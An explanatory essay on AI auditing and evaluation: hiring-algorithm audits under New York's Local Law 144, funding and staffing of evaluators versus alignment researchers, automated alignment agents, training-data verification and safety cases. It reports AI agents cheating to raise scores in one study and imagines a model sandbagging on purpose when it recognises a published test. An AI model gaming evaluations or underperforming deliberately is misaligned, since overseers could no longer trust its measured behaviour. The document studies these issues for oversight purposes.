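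An independent auditor can still have little effect if the law lets companies decide whether they need one. This happened with New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

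The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Lawyers in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws.

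In early 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues published *Null Compliance*. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Few of the others could be shown to have broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If a manager looks at the scores before choosing, the employer may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has judged its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

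Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an obvious reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply. Readers therefore cannot use the published audits to estimate how fair hiring tools are in general.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. They report that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies thought their products were exempt. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and tool vendors.

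The city did little to check compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

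A frontier AI law could avoid the worst of these faults. There are few frontier developers, so the law can identify them by computing power or, as Illinois does, by revenue, instead of asking each company whether it is covered. A regulator watching five companies would also not need to wait for complaints. But an AI law that required no level of safety would share New York's other weakness, because a developer could publish a worrying audit and release the model anyway.

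Official inspections need to be well targeted, even when they are frequent. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports a related trial in Gujarat, in which the state roughly doubled its inspections of some factories but had to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones officials chose themselves. Random checks are useful for keeping auditors honest, but officials who want to change companies' conduct should therefore spend most of their effort where they suspect serious problems.

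### Whether audits protect the companies they examine

The AI Now Institute thinks the main problem with audits would remain even if auditors were better. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), it argues that relying on audits could entrench the power of technology companies and draw attention away from stronger measures. A technical audit treats harm as a fault that the system's owner can repair. The owner then shows regulators the repaired system and continues to sell it, though the public might have preferred not to have it at all.

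If software claimed to judge job applicants' character from their faces, an auditor could find that it gave women lower scores, and the company could adjust it until the scores were equal. The software would then be certified as fair, but it would still be guessing at people's character from their faces. AI Now also objects that audits often leave the work of proving harm to people with far fewer resources than the companies. Large companies can help write the standards and sell the auditing tools.

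Evidence from frontier AI gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed California's auditor laws, which impose no obligations on them. Bauer-Kahan herself fears that companies will use tests merely to reassure the public.

Auditors can reply that audits have also changed products, and sometimes decisions about whether to sell them. In 2018 researchers named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, whose programs often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in photographs. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs for *Actionable Auditing*, the error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not examined, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The three named companies might have improved without the audit, but the gap between them and the other two suggests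 that publicity helped.

The auditors needed no invitation, because anyone could send photographs to the programs. They published without asking the companies for approval, and none of the companies could punish them by withholding future work. Outsiders can still audit a chatbot on sale to the public without an invitation, but not an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

The story is also relevant to AI Now's deeper objection, because a more accurate facial recognition program could be more useful for surveillance. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its program. The protests were probably the main reason, but campaigners had used the audits for two years to argue against such sales. Audits can therefore provide evidence for the stronger measures that AI Now wants.

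In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues had already proposed changes that would answer part of the criticism: legal protection and access for auditors whom the company did not hire, a board to accredit auditors, and a national incident reporting system to help auditors know where to look. These changes would make audits less dependent on companies, but auditors would still check products against a standard written by somebody else. To meet AI Now's objection in full, a legislature would also have to forbid some uses of AI, however well the product scored in an audit.

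## Do auditing and building compete for resources or depend on each other?

A law that requires audits creates demand for the few people who understand frontier models. Teams trying to make models trustworthy want to hire the same people. Spending on auditing therefore slows alignment research, unless the auditors' work also helps those teams.

### What the public figures show

METR, at least, is no longer short of money. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. A year later, METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, it then raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is nearly five times the roughly $15 million it had asked for, though donors may pay it over several years.

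AVERI, which develops audit standards but does not carry out audits, is much smaller. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and all other costs for two years, or about $464,000 per staff member per year.

Governments have more money. In October 2026 Britain promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table lists these figures alongside some of the best-known grants for building and alignment research. Open Philanthropy is a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and the Alignment Project is a grant programme led by the British institute.

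| Recipient or fund | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluation | About $71 million in commitments, in six months of 2026 |
| AVERI | Audit standards | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models, with some alignment research | £120 million added in October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Alignment research | £15 million at its launch in 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | Technical safety research | About $40 million offered in 2025 |
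| LawZero | Scientist AI | C$300 million in September 2026, after an initial $40 million |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so totals for each side would mean little. But LawZero's single grant is larger than all of METR's new commitments combined, which shows that outside funders have not abandoned building in favor of auditing.

The biggest omission is what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. Even a company willing to publish the figure would have trouble defining it. Removing dangerous biology from training data is safety work, but teaching a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales. The companies also provide support that isn't recorded as grants, such as the free tokens METR receives. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a British biosecurity programme.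 Since only the companies can train frontier models, their undisclosed spending probably favours building.

### Too few people

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the organisation struggled to hire enough researchers because of a lack of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* adds that METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Across the whole field, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes both testing and alignment.

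New laws could take up much of the time of people who can evaluate AI models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Suppose each evaluation took six people four months, or two person-years. If five developers each needed three evaluations a year, the evaluations alone would require 30 people working full time, compared with the 25 technical staff METR lists. The compliance audits would add to that work.

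Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the verification until enough private verifiers existed. That would help with the timing, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows when auditing and building compete. Suppose an AI model is dangerous with probability *q*, and an audit of a dangerous model leads to a remedy with probability *s*. The remaining risk is *q*(1 − *s*). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

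| Remaining risk | Ordinary audits, *s* = 0.4 | Better audits, *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, *q* = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Better training, *q* = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Better training and better audits each halve whatever risk remains. Either one alone cuts the risk from 0.12 to 0.06, and adding the other cuts it to 0.03. Success at one therefore shrinks the gain from the other but doesn't eliminate it. Since the two are equally effective, a funder who can afford only one should choose the cheaper.

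In the model, builders learn nothing from auditors. If builders instead need good audits to tell which training methods work, then with poor audits they reduce *q* only from 0.2 to 0.16, and the remaining risk falls from 0.12 to 0.096, a reduction of 0.024. With good audits they find the right methods and halve *q*, so the risk falls from 0.06 to 0.03, a reduction of 0.03. Building then reduces risk more alongside good audits than alongside poor ones, even though good audits leave less risk to remove.

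The influence can also be harmful. If builders train a model until it passes the auditors' tests, those tests may no longer find the faults that remain. Suppose this halves *q* to 0.1 but lowers *s* from 0.7 to 0.2. The remaining risk is then 0.08, higher than the 0.06 from good audits with ordinary training.

Nobody knows the values of *q* and *s* for a frontier model, but there is evidence that builders depend on measurements and can make them unreliable.

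### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do some of the builders' work. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery, inventing facts and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

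Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five public tests. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could read what the other four had found. The rules forbade agents to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on test questions, and an AI monitor read their code before each attempt.

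The researchers scored each method on each test by the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

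Anthropic, where Kirchner works, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. This favors the agents, because their best method from more than 150 attempts is compared with the average of single attempts that the researchers could not revise. The agents beat the best human proposal for deception by only 20%. They also cost less, at roughly $4 an hour for the use of Claude, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

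*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the paper on Anthropic's website, reports that the methods preserved general ability. The version with the more cautious title uses the phrase "largely preserving", which better fits a check of only three kinds of ability.

These agents could improve the models only because other people had already built tests for the ten faults. An agent has nothing to work towards if a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described a shortage of human researchers as the main limit on alignment progress. If agents can try hundreds of training methods with little human effort, those researchers will increasingly be needed to decide what to measure and to check the results. Evaluation would then become more valuable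 as building became easier.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### How training against a test spoils it

A good score means little if the developer trained the model on the test questions. Chen and colleagues' agents never saw the questions, but when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement still did not carry over to other tests. The researchers therefore used several tests for each fault and kept another hidden. But they also used the hidden test to choose which method to examine further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on that method. For an independent check, they used Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations with a model and looks for misbehaviour.

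The researchers could not do this in their most ambitious experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Petri produced both the scores that Sonnet was trying to raise and the final result. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can quickly produce a model that does well on Petri, but it is weaker evidence about faults that Petri misses. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

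In 39 of 1,601 attempts, a monitor caught an agent cheating to raise its score, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a better result by chance. In ten cases, the agent had made training data that imitated the format of a test.

Evaluators therefore need tests that builders never see, and must keep replacing them. Publication can ruin a test even if nobody deliberately trains a model on it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Barnes imagined a model recognising one of METR's published tests and doing a mediocre job on purpose.

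An evaluator can't easily keep her questions secret when the model runs on the company's computers, because she has to send them there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular, and considers cryptography and secure hardware as remedies. Until those work at scale, an evaluator should assume that the company may have seen any question she has asked, and write new ones for its next model. Writing new questions makes good evaluation more expensive, so builders and evaluators compete for money partly because each needs the other to stay separate.

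### Proving how a company trained its model

Outside auditors also depend on the builders. Suppose a company says that it removed dangerous biology from its training data. If the model fails biology tests, it may never have learned the subject, or it may be failing on purpose. An auditor would be more confident that the model never learned it if she could confirm that the company trained the model on the filtered data.

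Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their scheme, the company gives a verifier a record of the training run: the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and snapshots of the weights along the way. The verifier can check part of the record without repeating the whole run, by picking two neighbouring snapshots, training from the earlier one on the data listed between them, and seeing whether she arrives at the later one.

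She can also check which text the model saw recently, because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. If the company claims that the model saw certain pages just before a snapshot, the snapshot should predict those pages slightly better than similar pages the model had not yet reached. If it doesn't, the record is probably false. The company must also commit in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting weights, which makes it harder to invent a training history for a model it trained differently.

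Two chips can round the same calculation differently, and the differences grow during training, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match. This leaves a dishonest company some room to cheat. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results on different types of Nvidia chip by recording how certain numbers should round. They tested this on models with up to about 117 million weights, far smaller than frontier models.

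These methods require the company to show the verifier its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, but producing one is extremely slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), proving one training step for an image model with 10 million weights took about 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years.

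Small secret additions are the hardest to catch. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments, and in one of them the company trained on text it left off the list. A verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen segments has a 5% chance of including that one. The prediction test won't help her, because it requires the missing text.

A verified record also cannot show that the method worked. The company may have honestly applied a filter that missed half the dangerous papers. The verifier still has to confirm that the model the company sells is the one in the record, which would be easiest for someone working inside the company. These methods are best for checking large claims, such as a company's statement that it discarded 8% of its data, and are too weak to prove that nobody added a few harmful documents.

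### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines evidence from builders and auditors. The developer starts with the conclusion it wants to defend, for example that its model will not meaningfully help someone make a pathogen. The developer then sets out the claims that would support this conclusion and the evidence for each.

The developer might first claim that the model never learned the necessary biology. The builders can supply the data filter and the training record, and the auditor can repeat parts of the training run and try to teach the model the missing knowledge. The developer might also claim that a separate filter blocks dangerous requests, and the auditor can test this by attacking that filter.

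Setting out the argument this way exposes gaps that could go unnoticed in separate reports. If the model can search the web, it may find papers that the developer kept out of its training, so the claim that it lacks this knowledge is no longer enough, and protection depends mostly on the second filter. The two filters may also share a weakness. If both use the same list of technical terms, material containing a term missing from the list could get past both, so the developer should not count them as independent protection.

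Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes three arguments that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, or people can trust it not to try. The paper adds that developers may one day rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. Developers can often use the first argument for today's less capable models, but it will fail as models improve. They will then need stronger controls or better evidence of trustworthiness. Auditors can check many controls with existing methods, but evidence of trustworthiness will require progress in alignment research.

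Something close to this is already happening. Anthropic writes risk reports that argue for a conclusion. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August report. METR also said in its 2025 progress report that it planned to start work on safety cases for alignment itself.

The company writes the safety case, chooses its structure and knows where it is weakest. A reviewer who only checks the evidence for each claim could fail to notice that a necessary claim is missing. She should therefore also list the ways the model could cause harm before she reads the company's list.

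### Whether evaluation speeds up dangerous abilities

Some critics think evaluation does harm as well as using up resources. An evaluator who finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities has also found a better way to use the model. A well-known test gives engineers a target and investors a reason to spend. People now use METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete both as a warning and to compare products.

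Evaluators can reply that AI companies employ far more people to improve and measure models' abilities than evaluators do, so one more outside test makes little difference. This reply is fairly strong for tests of what a model can do, since companies would build many of those anyway for commercial reasons. It is stronger for tests of whether a model deceives people, which are little use for making the model better at writing software. Evaluators can also publish a result without the software that produced it.

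Alignment research carries the same risk. Training on people's ratings made models better behaved and much easier to sell. Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated researchers, and somebody could replace the tests for honesty with tests of hacking. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A funder who rejects evaluation on the grounds that it speeds up AI should apply the same standard to building.

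### Whether evaluation draws researchers from alignment

Staff moves are easier to observe. Joe Benton helped write the study by Wen and colleagues and a later one on automated safety training, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026). In late August 2026 he left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Josh Engels made a similar move from Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026).

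If the best hope is a new training method, these moves are a loss. A few dozen people can make a real difference to a field of several hundred, and only the companies have the models needed to try a method at full scale.

Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, another researcher inside a company may develop a good method that managers have no time to use. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wants companies to meet minimum safety standards and have outsiders confirm that they do. Such rules would give every company a reason to use the methods that alignment researchers produce.

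Engels gives a different reason to doubt that the field has lost him. At METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are good enough, which are questions alignment teams also ask. But he will depend on companies for access to their models, and may have less access than he would as an employee.

Kahn reports that frontier companies, in turn, often hire away people with the skills to audit them. METR pays high salaries partly to keep up, so evaluators and alignment teams are both competing for staff with companies that can pay more than either.

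Auditing and building compete less for people in much of the work of an audit. Miles Brundage told Kahn that audit teams could combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, non-profits and universities. An experienced accountant can check whether managers followed their release procedure, and a security specialist can try to steal the model's weights. Neither would otherwise be inventing training methods. But designing a test for hidden deception needs someone who could instead be working on preventing it.

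Funders could therefore reduce the competition most by training security specialists and corporate auditors to work on frontier AI, and leaving the few people who understand deception in models to write the tests that only they can write. Much of METR's new money will do little for safety if it only raises the salaries of people already working on safety.
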